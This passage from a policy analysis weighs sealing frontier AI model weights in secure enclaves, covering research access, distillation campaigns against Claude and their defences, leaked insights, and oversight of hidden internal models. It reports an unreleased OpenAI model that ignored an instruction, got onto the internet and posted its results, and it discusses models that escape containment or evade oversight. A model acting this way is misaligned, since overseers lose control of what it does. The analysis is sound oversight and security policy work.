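against two bytes for the token itself. The activations for a million tokens of text, a modest study, would take 93 days to leave through a line capped at 20 gigabytes a day. Screening software would also struggle to distinguish a file of activations from disguised weights, since both are long lists of numbers.

The analysis therefore has to happen inside the enclave. The developer could run experiments on request, for example by measuring how strongly a particular pattern of activations appears while the model answers a set of questions, and returning one score per question. It could also retrain a copy of the model, test whether its refusals survive, and return the results. The results are tiny, but if outsiders supply the code, somebody has to check that it does only what they say it does. Offering a fixed set of measurements is safer,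 but it limits researchers to experiments that the developer thought of in advance. Each retrained copy also needs its own chips.

Visiting researchers could avoid most of those limits by working at the site, as the developer's own interpretability staff would. They could test one idea on the model's internals in the morning and another in the afternoon. Even under escort, though, they would learn something about how the model works and how the company trains it. If each of Glasswing's 200 members sent two people, the site would have 400 visitors, but some of RAND's experts wanted only a few dozen people to have access to the weights. Visits make more sense for a handful of specialists, such as government testers, who may already have security clearances, or the independent evaluators whom the leading developers have promised to admit.

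A government might prefer its own copy because some tests involve secrets, such as details of weapons or flaws that an intelligence agency has found and not disclosed. If the agency used these to test a model on a company's machines, it would be sharing them with the company. On a classified network, the agency could test freely, inspect the model's internals and retrain it. The June order does not obviously require developers to give the government a copy, because a developer could give "access" by answering an agency's questions from its own site.

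A second copy in a second building has its own guards, administrators and suppliers, so some of its risks are independent of the first site's. Suppose each site has a 5 per cent chance a year of losing the weights through a failing of its own. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10 per cent.

An agency with long experience of keeping secrets might do better than 5 per cent. It could also use the model for hacking or surveillance, and the developer would have no logs of that use. Officials would get most of the benefit without a second copy if they ran their own tests in a secure room inside the enclave, provided the developer agreed not to record what they asked.

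### Who chooses, and who is left out

Developers now decide which security teams get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that access to models had become a competitive advantage alongside talent and data. OpenAI had already written in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate more of the decisions. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run work like Glasswing.

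OpenAI's approach works best for its milder models. It still picks a small group to use GPT-6 Cyber, and some researchers complained to TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can take a free model and strip out its safeguards. An enclave would make this selection harder to avoid, because its capped outgoing connection can serve only a limited number of people. Even with objective criteria, the developer would need a way to rank applicants who all qualify. Sending out finished results eases this problem for defenders, because many of them can share the connection.

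Academic scientists have fewer options than companies. Universities can apply to Anthropic as organisations, but a researcher applying alone can get only the defensive tier. More importantly, the security and biology programmes let people use a model's abilities but not study the model itself. Someone investigating whether Mythos deceives its users needs access to things like its activations or versions without safeguards. Anthropic did name "safety testers" among the groups it wanted to add to Glasswing. An enclave could run experiments at academics' request more cheaply than it could host their visits, if the developer set aside the chips and the staff to check the experiments.

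Foreign partners have been gaining access, but the US government can withdraw it. Glasswing's June expansion went well beyond its first partners, which were American. The export order then shut foreigners out of Mythos 5, and the government let American organisations back in first. Since October, Anthropic and the US government have jointly reviewed every new application for Anthropic's top tier, and Anthropic says they are working to admit more organisations abroad. An enclave on American soil would leave allied governments in the same position unless they obtained a copy of the weights, which would create another site to guard.

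It is often hard to find out the reasons for access decisions. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed general grounds on which Anthropic might reject an organisation, including the laws where it operates, the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible worries about theft or misuse, but an applicant in a particular country cannot tell from them whether it has a chance. Anthropic may also withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees a breach of its policies. By December it had published much more detail on what evidence to send, and rejected applicants could try again after seven days.

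The government has explained less than the companies. Mondaq points out that the June order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and that the test for which models it covers is secret. Secrecy about the test has a justification, since a published list of the hacking tasks that worry the National Security Agency would help other countries' hackers, but secrecy about the choice of partners is harder to justify. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use the arrangement against companies it is in conflict with. Tom's Hardware gave the example of Anthropic, which had already sued after the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk shortly before the Mythos preview. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology.

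## Does leakage through distillation defeat the scheme?

Even if nobody copies the sealed weights, some of what makes the strongest model valuable can get out in other ways. An outsider can buy access to the derivative and train a model on its answers. A thief can steal the derivative's weights from an ordinary data centre. A vetted user can pass on what the strongest model wrote, and an employee can leak the methods used to build it.

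| Leak | What the rival gets | How it compares with the sealed model |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider distils the model on sale | Teaching text for a model it must build and run itself | Usually weaker than the derivative at first, but the rival can add its own work |
| A thief takes the derivative's weights | The derivative, with no limits on its use | Weaker by the full gap between the two models |
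| A vetted user passes on the strongest model's answers | A limited amount of better teaching text | Could come close on the tasks that the text covers |
| Algorithmic insights escape | Methods for building models | Nothing to run at first, but possibly an equal model later |

### The campaigns against Claude

The first leak is the best documented. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that run networks of fake accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those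 of unrelated customers.

Anthropic said it identified the laboratories with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. The requests concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks. Some collected answers as training text, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A developer selling a derivative should therefore expect rivals to start copying each new version almost immediately.

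Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports higher numbers. It describes further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
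| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. But the periods differ, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the traffic. Some of the exchanges also served Moonshot's customers. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, saving at least some of the exchanges to train its models.

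Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that in July Moonshot denied the central accusation, that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

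An upload limit meant to stop the theft of a 5-terabyte model would not have stopped any of this, because it has to let ordinary answers through and distillers need only ordinary answers. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens of output, they came to 151 billion tokens, or about 300 gigabytes at two bytes per token. A service writing a trillion tokens a day would produce 92 trillion between May and July, so Alibaba would have taken about one token in 600.

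Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it did not sell to the public. This is only mildly encouraging for the enclave scheme, because a distiller could copy much of Mythos 5 through Fable 5, which shares its underlying model. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, states that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 launched on 9 June and was withdrawn for 19 days, and K3 was released in July, so Moonshot had about a month of access at most. If the accusation is right, either a few weeks of distillation can make a difference or the Fable data was a late and fairly small addition.

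### How much distillation can explain

The same agencies called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". But Toner had told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that distillation clearly helped but was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies could follow American ones so quickly. She said it was unclear from public information how much distillation contributed, and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that Chinese progress rests only on theft.

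Public evidence better supports Toner's view. NSA, CISA and FBI reason from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is good evidence that the companies value distillation but weaker evidence of how much their models gain from it. Their advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after R1 had come out early that year. The agencies may have classified evidence that settles the matter, but the published list is wrong as written.

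Distillation gives a rival training data. As Toner put it, a developer can use it to speed up or skip some phases of building a model, but not to steal a whole model. The rival still has to design an architecture, pretrain a large model on ordinary text, find the chips and make the system run. Moonshot had to do all of that for a model with 2.8 trillion weights. The answers it is accused of taking from Claude would have helped mostly in the later stages, when a developer teaches a pretrained model to write software, use tools and reason through long problems.

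A student model can also outperform its teacher. A White House memorandum of 23 April claimed that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The next day Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, published a counterexample. He tested models on ten scenarios built on real security flaws his team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. The flaws were not public, so a model could not have memorised the answers. It had to find and exploit each flaw on a budget of 5 million or 25 million tokens. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. A small Qwen model, which can run on a laptop when compressed, also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

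Lebovic cautioned that ten hacking scenarios do not represent everything a model does, and that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 outperformed GLM 5.1. The older Qwen 3.5 had scored well on public tests and very badly on his, so the change was recent. He did not establish whether the Chinese models were distilled from Opus 4.6, or how much of their skill came from it.

A student that only imitated its teacher would normally end up somewhat less capable, as in the controlled experiments described earlier. But these companies also use teachers to write exercises and grade attempts, then train the student by trial and error. If a program can check whether the student's code works, the student can learn solutions that the teacher never found. The student may also have several teachers. Anthropic reported that Zhipu took hacking answers from another American company's top model and used Claude mainly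 to grade them.

Anthropic found that distillation improved a student model's dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with nearly everything. Removing weapons knowledge from the derivative would therefore not fully solve the problem. A rival's student model may already have learned the facts from other text, and distilling the derivative would make it better at using them.

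### Defences and their measured effect

Developers look for distillers by checking for patterns in requests and account details. Thousands of accounts that send near-identical prompts at the same times, or share payment methods, are probably working together. Developers respond by blocking requests, banning accounts, setting tighter usage limits or asking for proof of identity.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model learns more from this reasoning than from the answer alone. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also hide it, showing users a summary or an encrypted version instead. During 2026 distillers repeatedly found ways to make models reveal it. Tom's Hardware describes a July campaign in which more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI 16,000 requests aimed at extracting it. OpenAI said the attempts did not necessarily succeed and that it had stopped the campaign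 by 28 July.

Finally, a company can give suspected distillers worse answers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtle changes that make the answers less useful for training. But a legitimate customer whom the company wrongly suspects would also get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also warn that distillers run their own quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives the only broad measurement, a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers harvested. The Straits Times reports that stolen reasoning fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level, and that Anthropic put the false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that on some days Anthropic found too little extraction to measure.

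Anthropic can count only the distillers it detects, so the true fall may be smaller. It described the evidence as early, and it had not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get round the new defences. The remaining traffic could still be large. A 90 per cent fall in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three laboratories had collected in total in the February account. A 99 per cent fall would leave 1.5 million.

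CNN Chile reports that Anthropic's defences also meant turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that some developers had to update their software. But Anthropic kept its best public model on sale to everyone else. For a developer worried only about distillation, these defences would be much cheaper than an enclave.

Distillers blocked by one company can turn to another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's Astra after Anthropic tightened its rules, and relied heavily on it for their latest models. Nobody has published technical evidence for this, and none of the three companies had confirmed it. Zhipu did something similar on a smaller scale. According to Anthropic, it gave up trying to copy Fable's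 hacking skills because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. A US government testing centre later judged the resulting model, GLM-5.3, the most capable at hacking so far of any model with published weights. An enclave developer that sells an older model would have to keep that model's safeguards up to date, or distillers would prefer it.

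### Stolen derivatives and talkative partners

A rival gains much more by stealing the derivative's weights than by distilling it. The thief has the whole derivative on the first day, and no company can monitor its requests or close its account. It can train a student on the full probabilities for every token instead of on text alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a model's weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind it. A developer that builds its derivative with its newest architecture therefore exposes that architecture to theft in every data centre that serves customers. Using an older design would avoid this, but the derivative would cost more to run or perform worse.

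The thief would still not have the sealed model or an easy way to get it. Training the stolen derivative further would be a research project, and the thief would have to supply the chips and ideas. However, the gap between the derivative and the sealed model could be small, as with GPT-6.1 Terra and Astra.

A vetted user has access to the better teacher. The experiments of Bao and colleagues suggest that a small student gains little from a much larger teacher, but Chinese laboratories have very large students, which could make good use of the sealed model's answers. The obstacle is volume. Take a partner organisation with 25 users, each drawing a million tokens a day. To collect the ten billion tokens of teaching text in the earlier example, it would need

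10,000,000,000 ÷ (25 × 1,000,000) = 400 days.

Ten such partners acting together would need 40 days. One partner might also need only 40 days if a billion well-chosen tokens were enough, and Anthropic found that distillers could gain a lot from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had harvested. A partner may not know that its access is being used for distillation, because the Chinese campaigns used credentials stolen from legitimate companies. But the developer has advantages with partners that it lacks with the public, because it knows each one, can set a low daily limit and can withhold the reasoning. Partners who receive only finished results, such as a list of flaws in their own code, get very little material for training another model.

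### Algorithmic insights

The fourth leak, of algorithmic insights, is the hardest to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists and identified 44 ways such insights could escape, in nine groups. The specialists rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. A company cannot keep insights on a few guarded servers, as it can with weights. Some of the most valuable insights, including the core mechanism of nearly all current language models, are simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

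A thief who steals the insights can apply them to every model it trains afterwards, but doesn't get a model to run, as it would by stealing the sealed weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model. But the thief needs enough chips, data and engineers to use them, so a criminal gang would rather have the weights, while Moonshot or DeepSeek could use either.

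The gain can be put into rough numbers. Better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to figures that RAND cites for language models from 2012 to 2023. If that pace still holds, a rival that obtained every insight from the past seven months would need only

0.5^(7/8) ≈ 55 per cent

of the computing it would otherwise use, almost as good as doubling its supply of chips. Few thieves would get everything, and some insights work only with others or on particular hardware.

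Sealing the weights does little to protect research insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a separate set of five security levels for insights and accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. At level 5, staff would work on the most sensitive insights only at approved sites, under travel restrictions and perhaps living there, and nobody would work in more than one of the top compartments. The last rule is especially awkward for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. The specialists mostly agreed that the high levels were expensive, but disagreed about whether the insights were worth the expense.

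Thefts of this kind have already happened. Toner told the senators that an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how it builds its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. An enclave at either company's offices would not have prevented these thefts. Toner advised protecting the whole chain and not spending so much effort on distillation that other routes get less.

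### How long the secret lasts

Suppose the sealed model is three months ahead of the best model on public sale. That number is an assumption, since developers rarely reveal how far ahead their internal models are. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best public ones by about four months. Adding the two gives

3 + 4 = 7 months

before anyone can download a model as good as the sealed one.

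The sum hides an assumption about rivals. If the three-month gap already existed when Epoch AI measured the lag, open-weight developers were already seven months behind the internal models, and the seven stands. But if sealing creates a new gap, it holds only if the rivals slow down as well. A rival that depends completely on copying public models would fall three months further behind when the public models did. A rival that depends on its own research would carry on as before and match the sealed model after four months, when it would be only a month behind the derivative. In general,

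months = 4 + 3 × *d*,

where *d* is the share of the three-month delay that passes on to rivals. The agencies' view of Chinese companies implies a *d* close to 1, and Toner's a much lower one. At 0.5 the secret lasts five and a half months.

The table changes one thing at a time, starting from seven months. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Change | Months until a rival matches the sealed model |
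|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Rivals do not depend on copying public models | 4 |
| A competitor sells an equal model one month after the sealing | 5 |
| Better defences against distillation add two months to rivals' lag | 9 |
| Stolen insights let a rival progress one and a half times as fast | 4.7 |
| The rival steals the derivative's weights on the first day | 3 |
| The rival steals the sealed weights on the first day | 0 |

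The sixth row assumes that the derivative is as good as the best public model, and that the thief then improves it as fast as the leading developers improve theirs. Selling a strong derivative from weakly guarded data centres could reduce the developer's head start over a state by more than half. The derivative therefore needs good protection too, though less than the sealed model.

General test scores may also be a poor guide to the ability in question. Lebovic's results are mixed. Two Chinese models had surpassed Opus 4.6 at hacking, but Qwen 3.5 did well on public tests and failed on unpublished flaws. If open-weight models generally do better on public tests than on real work, a state that wanted the sealed model for long research projects would wait longer than seven months for an open-weight model to match it.

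Developers may soon learn more about *d*. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on copying, their models should fall behind after Anthropic's new defences, unless the laboratories switch to copying OpenAI's models. Any such slowdown would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation until all the leading companies tightened their rules at about the same time.

### What the delay is good for

Rivals would need four months to match the model even if it were on sale, so sealing it delays them by only a further 3 × *d* months, or three months at best. Sealing could lose the developer up to $5.9 billion a year in sales on the earlier estimate, so defences against distillation are better value.

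Against theft, sealing can buy the whole seven months, because a state that stole the model would otherwise have it at once. The average gain depends on how much sealing lowers the risk. If it cut the chance of an early theft from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, to use invented numbers, the developer would gain

(0.50 − 0.10) × 7 = 2.8 months

on average, though in any one case the thief either has the model or does not. A developer that seals each new model in turn can also keep its lead for as long as it stays ahead in research, whereas one successful theft would wipe out the lead until the next model.

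Seven months before a comparable model became free to download would help defenders a great deal. Large software companies could use that time to repair many of the flaws that programmes like Glasswing find, but hospitals and power companies replace their systems more slowly. A developer could also give defenders this time through vetted access without an enclave, but a spy who stole the weights could then attack during the same months.

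A seven-month lead leaves only one month to spare after the six-month safety pause that Aschenbrenner had in mind, and a four-month lead is too short for it. A single company would also have to persuade its American competitors to pause.

Sealing the model helps least against dangers that become permanent once the ability is public. If a sealed model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, keeping it sealed would delay the danger only until somebody released an open-weight model with the same ability, which nobody could then recall. The months gained help only if governments use them to prepare, for instance by tightening checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

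## What happens to oversight when the strongest model is hidden?

The three-month head start in the previous section was an assumption, because outsiders cannot test a model they cannot use. They learn about hidden models from company announcements, accidents and the few visitors developers let in. Today the hidden gap, the difference in ability between a developer's strongest internal model and its best public one, opens when a new model finishes training and closes when the company releases it, but under the enclave scheme it would stay open.

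### How far ahead the hidden models are

How long a model stays inside the company is the easiest thing to measure. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025), an essay published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and would not reach the public for months. Another OpenAI model made headlines for its mathematics in May 2026 and was still unreleased in late July, when OpenAI pulled it back over safety concerns, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

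The only evidence that OpenAI staff used GPT-6 Astra before its release is indirect. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from about $160 in July to about $600 in late August, and Willison guessed that staff had just got the model later released as Astra. Anthropic's hidden models are better documented because METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from METR's report of 5 November, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended between July and October.

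| Model | Earliest sign of it inside the company | Public release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos class | Staff poll, March 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June | At least ten weeks |
| OpenAI's May mathematics model | May 2026 | Not released by late July | At least seven weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Late July 2026, on Willison's guess | Early September | Five or six weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | End of training, July 2026 | Not released by 5 November | At least three months |

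Most of these are minimum figures, since staff may use a model long before anyone outside hears of it. Three months therefore looks reasonable for 2026, but a fixed wait hides more ability when progress speeds up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9, a three-month wait hides

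3 × 1.9 = 5.7 months

of progress at the old pace.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed GPT-6 Astra later the same autumn, indicate how much a model can improve in one such step. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, at less than a third of the cost. Customers and independent testers could check that claim only once the model was on sale.

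Leaving out the hidden models also distorts the trend. Anthropic put its speed-up at 1.7 times in the safety report for a public model, Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone allow a calmer reading, in which Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within METR's margin of error, though, so the unreleased models are better evidence that progress is accelerating than of how fast.

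### OpenAI's perplexity scores

In November 2026 OpenAI took the unusual step of scoring its public models and a hidden one on the same scale, the log-perplexity score introduced earlier, where lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to that score, and can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as unsure.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
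|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model that began producing notable mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The test text is a snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. The graph runs up to GPT-6.2 and then, as Mowshowitz noted in thezvi, shows a further gap to the next internal model. So an outsider can see that OpenAI has a better model than the ones it sells, and can compare the size of that gap with earlier ones.

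Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses of perplexity listed by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It has an unknown floor, since no model can predict text perfectly, and apparent progress will slow as models approach it. It also misses whatever a developer adds after pretraining, which is the most serious problem for measuring a hidden gap. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as noted earlier, have similar perplexity scores even though reasoning models were developed between them, so a company that sold GPT-4 and hid GPT-5.2 would have appeared to be hiding almost nothing.

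The remaining weakness is that companies test on different text, and it is worse than it sounds because they also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same text equally well, at 0.24 bits per byte. One bit equals 0.693 on the scale above. If one company's tokens average 4 bytes and the other's 4.5, they will report

0.24 × 0.693 × 4 ≈ 0.67 and 0.24 × 0.693 × 4.5 ≈ 0.75.

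That difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it is meaningless. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worried that the graph does not correct for the change.

Microsoft's score is comparable to OpenAI's because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text and both companies divide text the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies might report bits per byte instead. Anthropic had published nothing similar. Mowshowitz thought securities law might be part of the reason, because Anthropic was in a restricted period until 14 December, following its share sale, and investors could ask why the numbers were missing from the prospectus.

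### What outsiders stop seeing

When a company releases a model, officials learn about it even if the company doesn't cooperate, because users complain, researchers run tests, journalists investigate and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that a model used only inside the company produces none of these signals. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site, and with drugs, where regulators see trial plans before testing starts. They also argue that internal use matters to everyone because the hidden models help build the public ones.

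Delaney and Acharya worry in particular about theft and untrustworthy models. A country that wants to move from close follower to leader has to steal the newest internal model rather than wait for the release. A model may be untrustworthy because a saboteur tampered with it or because it learned bad habits in training, and if it helps train its successors, it could pass the corruption on. Delaney and Acharya do not object to keeping models internal for a while, which they think gives defenders time to prepare, but they say officials are "flying blind" in the meantime.

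The events of July 2026 are the best evidence for these worries. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Transformer reports that the withdrawn mathematics model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. No customer could have used that model, so the public's usual ways of finding faults would not have caught the problem.

An enclave would probably have prevented both incidents from harming anyone outside. But the public heard about them because the models broke into other people's computers, which a sealed model would not have done. Outsiders would have seen only the derivative on sale, behaving well. Unless someone independent can examine the enclave's records, better containment makes it harder for outsiders to learn that a model needed containing.

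Hiding the strongest model could also concentrate power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes the risk that a company's best model speeds up its research, the faster research produces a better model, and the company has less and less reason to sell either. One or a few companies could eventually hold abilities that no rival can match and no government has examined, and the report suggests that this could disrupt democratic institutions.

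METR's figures give some idea of how fast such a lead could grow. METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to its use of AI, while stressing how uncertain that number was. If only one company had that advantage and its rivals kept to the old pace, its lead would grow every year by

0.9 × 0.80 × 12 ≈ 8.6 months

of old-pace progress. In reality OpenAI is speeding up its research in the same way, and open-weight developers trailed the best public models by only about four months in 2026. The fear becomes realistic if one developer pulls clear of all the others, and an enclave that also protects its research methods would make that somewhat more likely.

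### Disclosing facts without giving away the model

The usual objection to openness is that it helps the wrong people. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's heavy redaction of METR's report by saying that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Such a roadmap would worsen the dangers METR described. Announcing a strong hidden model could also show spy agencies where to look.

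The objection is stronger for some facts than for others. A perplexity score contains no method, so a rival learns how far behind it is but not how to catch up. Pachocki conceded that even this gives competitors a clearer picture, but published anyway. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading companies normally guard such numbers as trade secrets. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, took OpenAI's decision as proof that the numbers cannot be very sensitive, and urged Anthropic to do the same. The worry about thieves is also weaker than it sounds. Companies already advertise hidden models when those models solve a famous problem, and foreign intelligence services don't need a graph to know that OpenAI and Anthropic are worth attacking.

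An explanation of why progress is accelerating could save a rival months of work, but readers also need it to judge METR's conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the data.

Stix and colleagues propose sharing different information with different audiences. Before staff start using a new model, the company would write an internal version of the safety report that normally accompanies a release, and give it to cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. In exchange, the government might offer help with security or access to energy. Delaney and Acharya would require companies to tell the government about their most capable internal models, including how they use and protect them,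 and would have federal testers start work earlier in development. Both ideas suit an enclave because the reports are short enough to send over a low-bandwidth outgoing connection. An agency that holds the reports would become another target for spies, but stealing them would not give anyone the model.

### Which rules reach a model that nobody can buy

Most AI rules attach to release, so a developer that never sells its strongest model might expect to escape them. It would escape some.

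| Rule | Does it cover a model that only staff use? | What officials or the public get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, once the company uses it "extensively", a term the law leaves undefined | Confidential quarterly summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term, if the model has a link to New York | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
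| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, if the company uses it in the EU, but nobody has tested this | A general safety framework; reports of serious incidents |
| White House accord | It binds nobody legally | Whatever companies and their assessors publish |

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a sealed model needs no such report. But Kwon and Casper show that the law covers internal use separately. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter.

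The missing definition of "extensively" would matter little for a busy enclave, because a model that does much of a company's research is in extensive use by any definition. Only its first weeks would be in doubt. The weak summaries matter more. Officials receive the company's conclusions without the test results and have no independent way to check them. The company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to report between quarters. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so one quarterly summary might have to cover two new models.

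New York's version, due to take effect in January 2027, is nearly identical. It requires developers to register, so officials will know which companies to watch but not which models they have. It lacks California's protections for employees who report concerns, and those employees may be the only people able to contradict a misleading summary about a sealed model. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while collaborating with outsiders, and he thought the dismissals might discourage others.

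Kwon and Casper do not cover Illinois's SB 315. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, podcast host Rob Wiblin says a leaked draft of a federal bill would mostly cancel it, along with the California and New York laws. The draft, which he says Anthropic had been circulating, would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents.

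The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use. Systems made solely for scientific research are exempt, but speeding up a commercial product probably does not qualify. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to "placing on the market". But under a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles), a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that goes into service. An internal coding agent would seem to meet that test.

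The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, requires them to manage risks throughout a model's life, but it requires detailed model reports only when a model is placed on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal models, officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's procedures. If the recital applies to the code in the same way, a detailed report might still be due. An American developer could avoid the question by letting only staff outside Europe use its sealed model.

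The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to using independent outside auditors. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for the assessments it announced in November, and says those will start with models in training and internal use (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Although the accord is the least binding of these instruments, it has brought outsiders closer to hidden models than the statutes have, but only as far as each company allows.

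Courts can also act once something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### Evaluators inside the company

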